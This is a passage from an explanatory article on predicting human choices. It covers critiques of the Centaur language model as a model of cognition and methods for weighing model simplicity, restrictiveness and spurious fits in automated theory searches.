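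Yet Centaur predicts real participants well in this kind of memory test. In the preprint's results for digit span, it covers 84% of the distance from guessing to perfect prediction, compared with 74% for the cognitive model. The two findings are compatible because the digits stay in Centaur's input, where it can copy them however long the list is. It can learn from transcripts how often people fail on lists of ordinary length without having a limit that would make it fail on longer ones. An experimenter who used Centaur to find out how people's recall changes as lists grow would get the wrong answer.

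Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur can produce human-like behavior on its own, which is different from predicting a person's next choice from her earlier ones. Suppose someone plays a slot machine for 55 rounds, notices that it has stopped paying and plays another for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts that she will repeat her last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the model played by itself, it would never switch machines, because its predictions don't depend on rewards.

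Researchers let Centaur play with only its own choices and their outcomes as history. In one game, the better of two machines paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices simulated by a standard learning model in this game better than Llama did, but it adapted less clearly to the swap when it played by itself. In some runs it never switched. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialized model did, but its own choices did not show this effect. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it did worse than the specialized model at both prediction and simulation.

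Binz and colleagues had reported a better result from their own simulations of the horizon task, in which Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points against 52.8 for people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Both reports may be correct, since a model can earn a human-like total without adjusting to the number of rounds left. But researchers designed the task to measure that adjustment, so a simulation without it would be of little use to them.

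In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed information from the transcripts given to Centaur. They found that it still beat the cognitive models without any description of the task, but did worse than them in other tasks when they removed the participant's earlier choices. They attribute much of Centaur's advantage to dependencies between successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

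Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on three altered versions of the four tasks on which it had done best. One version removed the instructions, another kept only the sequence of key presses, and the third replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, regardless of the rest of the text. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when only the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

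The test with the misleading order is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The prompt placed the order to press J above the record of a real participant, who had never received it and often pressed something else. The best way to forecast that person's next response is to ignore the order, and Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to forecast people's responses. The test does show that Centaur gives more weight to a person's past behavior than to her instructions. It would be more serious if Centaur also ignored the order on a first trial, when it has no earlier behavior to go on.

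Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts than in any of the altered conditions. It did worse with the key presses alone, so it was using more than the earlier choices. But *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a subtler shortcut that these results don't rule out, in which a model relies on the recurring layout of stimulus, choice and feedback without using the content of the statements. Deleting whole blocks of text can't rule this out either, because it removes content and layout together. The 2026 paper therefore adds a condition that masks the content. It also covers 32 tasks, compared with four in each of the two earlier critiques.

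Binz and colleagues appear not to have published a formal reply to these critics, but Binz gave Namazova's team feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur. He also told O'Grady that researchers could use the model to try out experiments before running them with people, or to develop new theories. Namazova's results count most directly against trying out experiments this way, because it requires simulated participants.

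The *Nature* paper reports that Centaur succeeded with new cover stories and an added option, but this does little to answer the charge that it uses a shortcut, since people may repeat their choices in new tasks too. The response times are more informative, because people tend to answer more slowly when a choice is more uncertain. Across nearly 4 million responses, Centaur's uncertainty accounted for response times better than the cognitive models' uncertainty did (a conditional R² of 0.87 against 0.77). Centaur's probabilities therefore track something besides the choices themselves, but any model that could distinguish easy choices from hard ones might do the same, however it did so.

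### Using a predictor to improve a theory

A model can be useful to theorists without being a theory. When an interpretable model fails to predict a choice, the model may be missing something, or the person may have chosen partly at random. *Scientific regret minimization* uses a strong predictor to help tell these apart. If the predictor gets the choice right, the interpretable model is probably missing a pattern. Training the predictor normally requires a large dataset for the same task, but Binz and colleagues avoided this by using Centaur.

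They applied it to an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who chose between two products. Four experts of differing reliability had rated each product as good (1) or bad (0). The original researchers had compared three strategies, each of which takes a weighted sum of each product's ratings and converts the sums into choice probabilities with the softmax rule. Binz and colleagues also gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning. One of its explanations was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

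When the researchers put this rule into a formula, it fitted better than the original three. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters and is better when lower, was 181.7. Centaur's was 72.5, so the rule missed a good deal of predictable behavior. The researchers examined the ten choices on which the two models differed most. Each time, the person had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had favored it. So they replaced the strict rule with a blend of equal weighting and "take-the-best," which follows the most reliable expert whose ratings of the products differ. A parameter σ between 0 and 1, fitted to each person, sets the share of take-the-best. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

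Suppose that only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable ones like product B.

| Model | Weights, from most to least reliable expert | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-additive | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Equal weighting | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Take-the-best | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 1 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek-R1's rule | equal, or take-the-best in a tie | 1 | 2 |
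| Blend with σ = 0.7 | 1, 0.65, 0.475, 0.3875 | 1 | 0.86 |

DeepSeek-R1's rule favors B for everyone. The blend favors A for anyone whose σ is above about 0.62, and B for everyone else.

The new model is itself a weighted-additive strategy, because blending two sets of weights gives another set of weights, in this case 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ. Binz and colleagues take its success as evidence that people combine heuristics instead of following a weighted-additive strategy, but it can't support that contrast. It is evidence against everyone using the particular weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. It does not show whether a person combines two heuristics or simply trusts some experts more than others. The researchers also scored the blend on the same participants whose choices had suggested it, which makes the good fit less surprising.

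Centaur was still useful here because it identified choices that follow an intelligible pattern in the ratings. It could mislead a modeler in tasks where its predictions depend on the order of earlier responses, because the modeler would search the options for a pattern that existed only in the person's habits.

### What breadth is evidence for

Accurate prediction across 160 experiments makes it very unlikely that Centaur's success is an accident of one dataset. It also indicates that behavior has regularities the specialized models miss, although the unequal comparison makes it hard to tell how many. But it is much weaker evidence that the experiments have a common explanation. One network can store unrelated regularities for memory and for gambling. It can also predict slightly better in every experiment by learning a habit that people bring to all of them, such as repeating their last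 response.

More data of the same kind would not settle this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses, including studies of child development and different cultures. A model trained on it might predict the behavior of more kinds of people and still rely on the same shortcuts.

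A more informative kind of breadth is predicting the same person's behavior across different tasks. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that uses a participant's record from one experiment to predict what they will do in another. Its score was better than the original Centaur's by 0.11 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.17). To benefit from the earlier record, a model has to pick up something about the person that carries over to the new task. That could be a psychological trait, such as a willingness to explore, or merely a preference for one response key. Researchers could tell these apart by changing which key stands for which option between the two experiments.

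## How is a model's simplicity measured, and what does it show?

In the product-choice experiment, the blend of two heuristics fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, with one parameter per person instead of 70 billion shared ones. Its simplicity is an obvious reason to prefer it as an explanation, but simplicity has several meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, a theory may be simpler because it posits fewer entities, has fewer adjustable parameters, makes fewer extraneous assumptions, or gives a more unified explanation. Researchers who compare choice models usually count parameters or measure the length of the model's description. How much behavior a model rules out is separate from its simplicity, and matters more to whether a good fit is evidence for the model.

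### Counting parameters

The most basic measure is k, the number of parameters researchers fit to the data. Adding a parameter can never worsen a model's best fit, so researchers have to weigh k against any improvement in fit. They usually measure fit by the log-likelihood, ln L, in nats. This is the average −ln p used to score Centaur, multiplied by the number of choices and negated, so higher is better.

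Two formulas combine fit with the number of parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here n is the number of choices and ln L is the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values. Lower scores are better, so an extra parameter is worth including under AIC (the Akaike information criterion) only if it raises ln L by more than 1 nat, and under BIC (the Bayesian information criterion) only if it raises ln L by more than ½ ln n.

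The penalties differ because the formulas estimate different things. AIC estimates how well the fitted model would predict a new dataset of the same size. A useless parameter fits some of the noise in the current data, which raises ln L by half a nat on average. The new data has different noise, so the parameter lowers ln L there by about half a nat. The ln L from the original fit therefore overestimates the ln L on new data by about 1 nat per parameter.

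BIC approximates the probability a model gives the data, averaged over all the parameter values the model allows. As the number of observations, n, grows, the range of values that fit well narrows in proportion to 1/√n. More of the values being averaged then fit badly, which lowers the log of the average, relative to the best fit, by ln √n, or ½ ln n, per parameter.

If a parameter does nothing, chance alone will raise ln L by more than 1 nat in about 16% of datasets, so AIC will favor keeping the parameter that often, however large the dataset. BIC will favor keeping it in about 0.9% of datasets with 1,000 choices and 0.02% of those with a million. With enough data, BIC will almost always select the true model if it is one of the candidates. AIC is meant for prediction, where a useless parameter with a fitted value near zero does little harm.

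Suppose one choice model has six more parameters than another. The table shows how much the larger model must improve the log-likelihood to be preferred.

| Number of choices | AIC, total nats | BIC, total nats | BIC, nats per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 20.7 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 41.4 | 0.00004 |

An improvement of 0.021 nats per choice is substantial. It is about what a model gains by predicting 60% instead of 50% when 60% of people choose an option. An improvement of 0.00004 is what it gains by predicting 50.5% instead of 50% when the true share is just under 50.5%. BIC's total penalty is twice as large for the larger dataset, but it is spread over a thousand times as many choices.

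On large datasets, BIC therefore hardly penalizes complexity. If a more complex model wins under BIC on a million choices, its extra parameters capture something real, but the effect could be trivial. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in a draft of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, point out that cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, also tends to favor more flexible models as datasets grow. If behavior has many small causes, the winning model will keep getting bigger as researchers collect more data.

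### Description length

Two equations can have the same number of parameters even though one fits on a line and the other fills a page. The minimum description length principle takes the form into account as well. It recommends the model that gives the shortest total message when someone first describes the model and then uses it to encode the data:

description length = length of the form + length of the parameter values − ln L

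The last term is the length of the observed choices in an efficient code, which uses −ln p nats for an event of probability p, so choices that the model predicts well take less space. Parameter values need a precision of only about 1/√n, since further digits would barely improve the fit, so each parameter takes roughly ½ ln n nats. The last two terms together are therefore about half of BIC.

Ordinary BIC leaves out the length of the message needed to state the model's form. If there are K candidate forms and no reason to favor any of them, stating which one is used takes ln K nats. That is only 1.1 nats for three rival theories, but 13.8 nats for a million candidate equations, as much as the penalty for four more parameters at 1,000 choices. Adding this length offsets the advantage of a large search, which tries many wrong forms and may find one that fits well by luck. On BIC's scale, the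 correction is 2 ln K. K has to include every form that the search could have returned, not only those it scored. The programs that a language model might write are hard to count, but −ln of the probability it gave to a program's text could replace ln K.

The forms need not all have the same cost. A natural choice is to make longer equations cost more, but length depends on the language in which someone writes them. In a common version of prospect theory, the decision weight for a probability p is

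w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

where γ controls the curvature and δ the overall height. Compare this with a made-up alternative, w(p) = p + a·p·(1 − p). In a language with five arithmetic operations (including powers), the symbols p and 1, and two parameter symbols, the prospect-theory formula takes 17 symbols and the alternative takes 9. (These counts use a notation without brackets.) Each of the nine available symbols costs ln 9 nats, so the formulas cost 37.4 and 19.8 nats, and the alternative is simpler.

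Suppose the language also had two more functions, one that converts a probability to log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and one that converts it back. The prospect-theory formula is a straight line in log odds, with slope γ and intercept ln δ, so it would now take only 7 symbols, while the alternative would still take 9. With eleven symbols available, the description lengths are 16.8 nats for prospect theory and 21.6 for the alternative, so prospect theory is simpler, even though both formulas make the same predictions as before.

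Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to define simplicity without depending on a language. The complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that makes a universal computer U print it:

C_U(x) = min{length(q) : U(q) = x}

Changing the computer or the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. The constant is the same for every x, so it hardly matters for very long objects. But it can easily be larger than the length of a short equation, so the theorem does not settle which of the two weighting formulas is simpler. There is also no general procedure for computing C_U(x), because nobody can always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually print x.

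Some automated searches penalize long programs, so the functions their designers build in affect which model scores best. If loss aversion is one of those functions, the program for prospect theory will be short, partly because the designers already knew the theory.

### How much could the model have fitted?

A model can have few parameters and still fit almost anything. For example, the rule "choose A if sin(θx) is positive, and otherwise choose B," where x describes the problem, has only one parameter, θ. Yet if the values of x are suitably spaced, θ can be set to reproduce any pattern of choices.

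*How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) argues that psychologists are wrong to treat a good fit as support for a theory. A good fit doesn't show which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or whether other results were likely. In the earlier problem where 15 participants chose gamble B 63% of the time, the standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the data would not firmly rule out a true rate of 50%. When one gamble is better in every outcome, nearly any theory predicts that most people will take it, so a correct prediction does little to show which theory is right.

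Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe responded with six examples of lasting theories that they said had first gained support from good fits alone. *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* dismisses the three psychological examples as flawed. It treats the other three, including Kepler's, as examples of good practice, because it was clear what those theories ruled out and the data could plausibly have contradicted them. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) also holds that a fit strongly supports a theory only if the theory might plausibly have failed the test.

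Two measures from economics put numbers on this argument. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a theory's *completeness* as the share of the achievable improvement over a baseline that it captures:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

The data come from 179 students in Zurich. For each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes, each student stated the sure amount they considered as good as the lottery. The baseline predicts that people will state the lottery's expected payoff. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table, which predicts each response from the average of other responses to the same lottery.

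| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, completeness is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 0.95, or 95%. Most of its error of 67.38 comes from differences between people, which no rule based only on the lottery could predict. By the same measure, the best tested model of how people make up "random" coin flips was only 24% complete.

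The 95% figure applies only to new responses to the same 50 lotteries. A lookup table also needs many responses per problem. The Zurich data have about 178 per problem, while choices13k has about 16, so a table built from choices13k would be a much noisier benchmark for the mixture of theories.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues noted that they could not tell whether prospect theory was 95% complete because it matched behavior or because it could have matched almost any data. To separate these possibilities, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in the published version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2026), measure *restrictiveness*, which is how badly a theory fits synthetic data:

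r = E[min over θ of d(f_θ, f)] / E[d(f_base, f)]

Here f is a synthetic dataset drawn at random from those that count as conceivable, f_θ is the theory's prediction with parameters θ, f_base is the baseline, and d is the discrepancy between two sets of predictions, such as the average squared gap. E is the average over many synthetic datasets. A theory with r = 0 can fit all of them perfectly, and one with r = 1 fits them no better than the baseline.

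The measure uses approximate fit because two models can exactly fit the same share of possible datasets but differ in how close they come to fitting the rest. Suppose an outcome between 0 and 1 is observed under two conditions. One model requires the outcome to be higher under the second condition. Another divides the possible pairs of outcomes into a checkerboard and allows only every other square. Each model can exactly fit half of the possible datasets, but the checkerboard model comes very close to fitting the rest, so its restrictiveness is about 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the first model.

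For the 25 gains-only Zurich lotteries, each synthetic answer had to lie between the lottery's two prizes, and clearly better lotteries had to get higher answers. The table compares prospect theory with three models from that paper. Disappointment aversion gives extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what the lottery is worth to the person. In the level-1 model of strategic games, people apply the softmax rule to each action's average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. The regression predicts how many households in Indian villages will take up microfinance.

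| Model | Parameters | Restrictiveness (r) | Average fit to synthetic data (1 − r) | Completeness on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Level-1 with softmax | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Regression on eight village statistics | 8 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Prospect theory has only three parameters, but it captures about 72% of the possible improvement on random data, so its 95% on real data is less impressive than it looks. The level-1 model is less complete, but its success is more informative because it fits real data far better than random data. Disappointment aversion fits real data worse than it fits the average random dataset, so the restrictions it adds seem to be mistaken. The regression has the most parameters of the four models but is much more restrictive than prospect theory, although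 the two concern different tasks.

A theory should score well on both completeness and restrictiveness because a high score on either is easy to get alone. A lookup table is complete but rules out nothing, while an arbitrary rule with no parameters rules out nearly everything and is usually wrong. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang also give a practical reason to value restrictiveness. With enough data, a very flexible model will fit any dataset, perhaps by learning details that do not carry over to other settings. When a restrictive model fits, we have more reason to expect its structure to hold elsewhere.

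The two scores can also show which parameters are useful. Adding γ, the curvature of the decision weights, makes prospect theory much more complete and only modestly less restrictive, whereas adding δ, the height of those weights, makes it much less restrictive for a small gain in completeness. BIC would penalize both parameters equally. Restrictiveness also depends on the task. For prospect theory, it rises to 0.57 on a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 on a set of six-outcome lotteries, so a good fit to those lotteries would be stronger evidence than a good fit to two-outcome lotteries.

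Researchers usually expect a theory's parameters to fall within a range, and these expectations rule out behavior too. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) drew parameter values from distributions based on earlier studies instead of fitting them to the Zurich data. On average, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept 3%. So about two thirds of prospect theory's success on these lotteries could have come from parameter values researchers already had reason to expect.

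A newly discovered model has no earlier estimates, and its restrictiveness is easy to overstate. A search might return a two-parameter equation that fits most synthetic data badly, but it would have returned a different equation if the data had been different. To measure the flexibility that produced the good fit to the original data, researchers would need to rerun the whole search on each synthetic dataset. Afterwards, they could apply the equation to a new experiment without changing its form or parameter values. This would test a single definite prediction.

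### Is a simpler model more likely to be true?

Philosophers long held that data alone cannot determine which curve to draw through a set of points, so the choice must depend on simplicity, prior probabilities or background theory. Forster and Sober argue in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994) that the data can support an inference about the curve's form, because Hirotugu Akaike's work, the source of AIC, provides a way to estimate from the data how accurately each form will predict. Simplicity matters in this argument because extra parameters fit noise.

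The argument supports simplicity as a guide to accurate prediction, but a false model can predict better than the true one, as in the earlier example of loss aversion. If the small experiment had estimated the extra weight on losses at its true value of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.4, including it would have raised the log-likelihood by only ½ × (0.3/0.4)² = 0.28 nats, and AIC would have favored the false model without it. With a hundred times as much data, the gain would be 28 nats and AIC would favor the true model.

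A researcher can also lower an equation's AIC without changing its predictions. Suppose an equation's only adjustable parameters are three constants fitted to the data. If the researcher writes their values into the equation as fixed numbers, it no longer has any adjustable parameters, and its AIC falls by 6. Forster and Sober raised this difficulty themselves. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) argues that balancing fit against simplicity works only for models that one has a positive reason to consider apart from the current data, and that the difficulty arises from breaking this rule.

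A discovered equation often breaks this rule, because nobody had thought of it before the search. Its constants therefore count as parameters if the search set them using the same data, even if they are published as fixed numbers. Constants set with other data don't count, because they cannot have been fitted to noise in the current dataset. In the product-choice experiment, Centaur has an AIC of 72.5. The log-likelihood of choice probabilities cannot be positive, so AIC is always at least twice the number of parameters counted. The score therefore cannot include a penalty for the roughly 105 million parameters that Binz and colleagues added in fine-tuning. Whether leaving them out is fair depends on whether choices from this experiment were used to set them.

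Learning theory offers another argument for simple models. Suppose researchers list K models in advance and test them on n independent choices. With at least 95% probability, no model's true error rate exceeds its error rate in the sample by more than

√[(ln K + ln 20) / (2n)]

For 1,000 choices, this margin is 6.2 percentage points with 100 models and 9.2 points with a million. Any given language has few short equations, so limiting a search to them gives a tighter guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the number of models listed, so a hundred convoluted models listed in advance would get the same guarantee as a hundred simple ones. It also covers only predictions for choices from the same source, and the best model on the list may still be false.

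Large neural networks show that a model can predict well without being small. With Psych-101's 10.7 million choices, BIC's penalty is about 8.1 nats per parameter. Centaur's fine-tuning added 105 million parameters, so its penalty comes to about 80 nats per choice. The fine-tuning clearly improved predictions for held-out participants, but by only 0.14 nats per choice, so BIC would strongly reject it. However, BIC's derivation assumes far more choices than parameters, so the formula does not apply here, and Centaur's parameter count is not a useful guide to how well it will predict.

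Such networks don't need to be restrictive either. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks able to classify new photographs accurately could also memorize photographs with randomly assigned labels. Training on real labels may well lead to a smoother function than memorizing random ones, which would make the trained network simple in some other sense. If so, neither the number of parameters nor the length of an equation measures the kind of simplicity that helps.

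In *When is the simpler theory better?*, Sober says the hard problem is explaining why a theory's simplicity should bear on what the world is like. He thinks model selection can solve it in some cases and likelihoods in others. To see how likelihoods might help, suppose each person's loss weight is nearly the same in a gambling task and a shopping task. We would expect this agreement if a single trait governs both, whereas it would be a coincidence if two unrelated traits do. The single-trait theory is simpler, but the reason to believe it is that it makes the observed agreement more probable.

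Without such evidence, we have little reason to expect the true account of a choice to be short, and Peterson and colleagues suggested that small datasets may have kept theories too simple. Competing models can also be equally simple. The two models that predicted a 26% chance of gambling on the 100 each have one adjustable parameter, so we cannot tell which is right by counting parameters.

The case for simplicity is easier to make when the goal is understanding. Sober considers it obvious that simpler theories are easier to remember, manipulate and test. A researcher can work out by hand that the blend of heuristics changes its preferred product when σ passes 0.62, and can then choose new expert ratings that would move that threshold. To find a similar threshold in Centaur, the researcher would have to run it on many transcripts. The blend has this advantage even if it is false, but how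 much simplicity helps depends on who is using the model. For example, the shorter version of prospect theory's weighting formula is easier to work with only for someone used to thinking in log odds.

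## How can a large search be kept from finding a rule that is not there?

An automated search may score thousands of candidate models on the same choices, and the best score is probably due in part to luck. A *spurious fit* is a good score that comes from chance or a quirk of the dataset rather than from a regularity in behavior. Researchers can penalize a model's score for the number of forms in the search, as the corrected version of BIC does, but nobody can count the forms that a language model might have written. They can also test the best-scoring model on new choices, although this doesn't show whether a different model would have passed the same test.

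### Selection by chance

Suppose a model correctly predicts 80% of choices in the long run. On 1,000 held-out choices, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a researcher who tests only this model will rarely see a score above 83%. But if a search tests 10,000 equally good models whose scores are independent, the highest score will on average be 3.85 standard errors above 80%, making the winning model look about 4.9 points better than it is.

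| Equally good models tested | Average inflation, independent scores | Average inflation, scores correlated at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 10,000 | 4.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |

In practice the scores are correlated, because many candidates make nearly the same predictions. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would disagree on 32% of choices. If they disagree on only 8%, their scores have a correlation of 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. An easy set of choices then raises all the scores together without helping any one model stand out. The luck specific to each model has half the standard error, √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, so the inflation is also half as large. It is smaller still if a few models are truly better than the rest, because fewer models then have a chance of scoring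 highest.

Even 2.4 points would matter, because the mixture of theories beat neural prospect theory by only 1.8 points in predicting majority choices. Peterson and colleagues compared a handful of model classes over 50 divisions of a large dataset, so selection can't explain much of their result. But a search through thousands of programs on 1,000 choices could produce the same lead even if there were no real difference.

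A researcher can remove this bias by testing the winning model once on a final test set of 1,000 choices that played no part in the search. The model's luck on the old choices does not carry over, so its expected score is its true accuracy of 80%, however many models the search tried. The score can still be off, with a standard error of 1.3 points, but it is about as likely to be too high as too low. If she tests five finalists and reports the best, her reported score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If she uses the result to improve the model, the test set becomes part of the search.

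### Reusing held-out data

Most automated searches use some held-out data repeatedly, because each round of proposals builds on the scores from the last. Rmus and colleagues divided their data into three parts. They put one part in the language model's prompt. They used the second, the validation set, to choose the best candidate after each round, which they added to the prompt before the language model proposed three more. They saved the third for a final comparison with published models. On this third part, the discovered model for a product-choice task had an average BIC of 39.4, against 52.0 for the best published model (lower is better). For a planning task, the scores were 432.5 and 437.4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

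Without the third part, counting the models proposed would have understated the danger. One run proposes 30 models, three in each of ten rounds. If those 30 had been listed in advance and tested on 1,000 choices, the guarantee from learning theory given earlier would put the true error rate at most 5.7 points above the observed one. But the search uses the results of each round to propose the next models, so different results could have led to different proposals. Any of three models could have been best after the first round, and any of four after each later round (the three new ones and the previous best). Over ten rounds, the run could have scored any of 786,432 models, which weakens the guarantee to 9.1 points, even without accounting for parameter fitting.

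Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use this kind of counting to show that feedback with a short description causes less overfitting. They also simulated a researcher who tried to predict a coin flip from 10,000 irrelevant variables, with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. She kept a variable only if its correlation with the coin flip had the same sign in both sets and exceeded one standard error in each. She combined the 500 of these with the largest training correlations into one classifier. It was right on over 63% of the held-out cases, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new cases.

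A short calculation reproduces the 63%. About 500 of the irrelevant variables, or 5%, pass both checks by luck. Passing requires a held-out correlation above 0.01, and the average among those that pass is about 0.015. Together they contribute a signal of 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6, against noise with a standard deviation of √500, or about 22.4. A signal of 0.34 standard deviations gives the right answer 63% of the time. The researcher scored only one finished classifier on the held-out data, so correcting for the number of finished models would have changed nothing. Cross-validation would not have helped either, because she would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the result.

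Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls access to the held-out data. The researcher submits a model, and the algorithm compares the model's average scores on the training and held-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus a little random noise, the algorithm returns the training score, and the researcher learns only that the model has not overfitted by much. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm returns no more scores. In the coin-flip simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In a second simulation, where 20 of the variables were related to the outcome, the researcher could still find a good classifier.

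The number of models a researcher may submit can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided that few of the models overfit. But to guarantee answers within 5 points for 10,000 submissions, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 8.4 million held-out cases, even if only one submission is allowed to overfit. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulations and say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use. A search that selects models for their training scores will also reach the limit on overfitting quickly, since it favors models that overfit. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) recommends that researchers form hypotheses on one dataset and use a protected one only to confirm them before publication. For most choice experiments, collecting a fresh test set would be easier than meeting the theorem's requirements.

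### Testing the winner against a benchmark

When researchers can't collect fresh data, they can estimate how good the winner would look by luck alone. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests the hypothesis that the best of many models is no better than a benchmark. For each model k, let f̄_k be its average advantage over the benchmark across n observations, for example in squared error. The test statistic is the largest advantage:

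V = max over k of √n · f̄_k

The researcher then resamples the observations with replacement, perhaps 500 times. Each time she computes the largest value across the models of √n · (f̄*_k − f̄_k), where f̄*_k is model k's average advantage in the new sample. Subtracting f̄_k sets every model's advantage to zero on average, so these values show how large the best advantage would be if no model were really better. The p-value is the share of these values that exceed V. She uses the same resampled observations for every model, so the method accounts for the correlations between scores.

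White applied the test to 3,654 models of daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index over 758 days. Each model used three of 29 indicators popular with traders, and the benchmark was a constant. The best model had a p-value of 0.107 when White treated it as the only one tested, which some researchers would call borderline. When he accounted for all the models searched, the p-value rose to 0.367. If the models had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have looked that good by luck, and the p-value would have been close to 1. But they overlapped so much that the correction was about as large as it would have been for four independent models.

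Researchers applying this method to a choice model would resample whole participants, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. They would also need the scores of every model the search tried, including those from abandoned earlier runs. White treats the list of models as fixed, but a language model that receives feedback would have proposed a different list if the data had been different. To correct for that, researchers would need to repeat the whole search on data that contain no real pattern and count how often it reports one.

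### Different models that fit equally well

Even on a fresh test set, equally accurate models can describe different processes, which is known as the Rashomon effect. In the product-choice experiment, where four experts were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the blend of two heuristics used weights of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875 for a person with σ = 0.7. A later search returned a rule that raises each expert's accuracy to a power γ. With γ = 2.7 and the largest weight scaled to 1, its weights are 1, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.33. When ratings are either good or bad, the two rules lead to the same choice in every possible pair of products, but the first describes a person who combines two strategies and the second describes a person who exaggerates differences in reliability.

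Changing the experts' accuracy would make the blend and the power rule favor different products. If the experts were right 95%, 94%, 93% and 92% of the time, the blend would keep its old weights, because it uses only the experts' ranking. It would still favor a product liked only by the best expert over one liked only by the two worst (1 against 0.86). The power rule would give the experts almost equal weights and favor the product liked by the two worst (1.86 against 1).

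A designed experiment of this kind needs far fewer choices to tell two models apart than the original mix of problems does. Suppose two models disagree on 4% of choices, and one is right on 60% of those. On 1,000 choices its lead is 0.8 points, with a standard error of about 0.6, which is too weak to show which model is better. If the researcher instead chooses 1,000 problems on which the models always disagree, and the better model is still right on 60% of them, its lead is 20 points with a standard error of about 3. She would need 25 times as many choices from the original mix to get equally strong evidence.

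### Theories a language model already knows

Language models have usually been trained on the textbooks, so a search that relies on a language model may return a theory because it was in the training data. One advantage is that a search that mostly proposes ten well-known theories has few chances to find a lucky fit, and those theories already have evidence behind them. But the search may never propose the true rule if nobody has written about it, and a theory the language model learned in training can look like an independent discovery.

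In the planning task, the best program that Rmus and colleagues obtained resembled a candidate model from the paper that supplied the data. They tested their prompts for contamination and found no trace of it. Such a test can detect a memorized passage, but a language model can learn a theory without memorizing any particular text about it.

Held-out data can also lose their value if the language model proposing theories was trained on a paper that reports which theory best fits the dataset. The model's proposals then depend on the whole dataset, including any part that researchers later hold out. Only choices that people made after the model's training data ended, or that nobody has described in public, can serve as held-out data for that model. Two searches that use language models may also agree on a theory because their models were trained on the same source.

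### How AutoCog works

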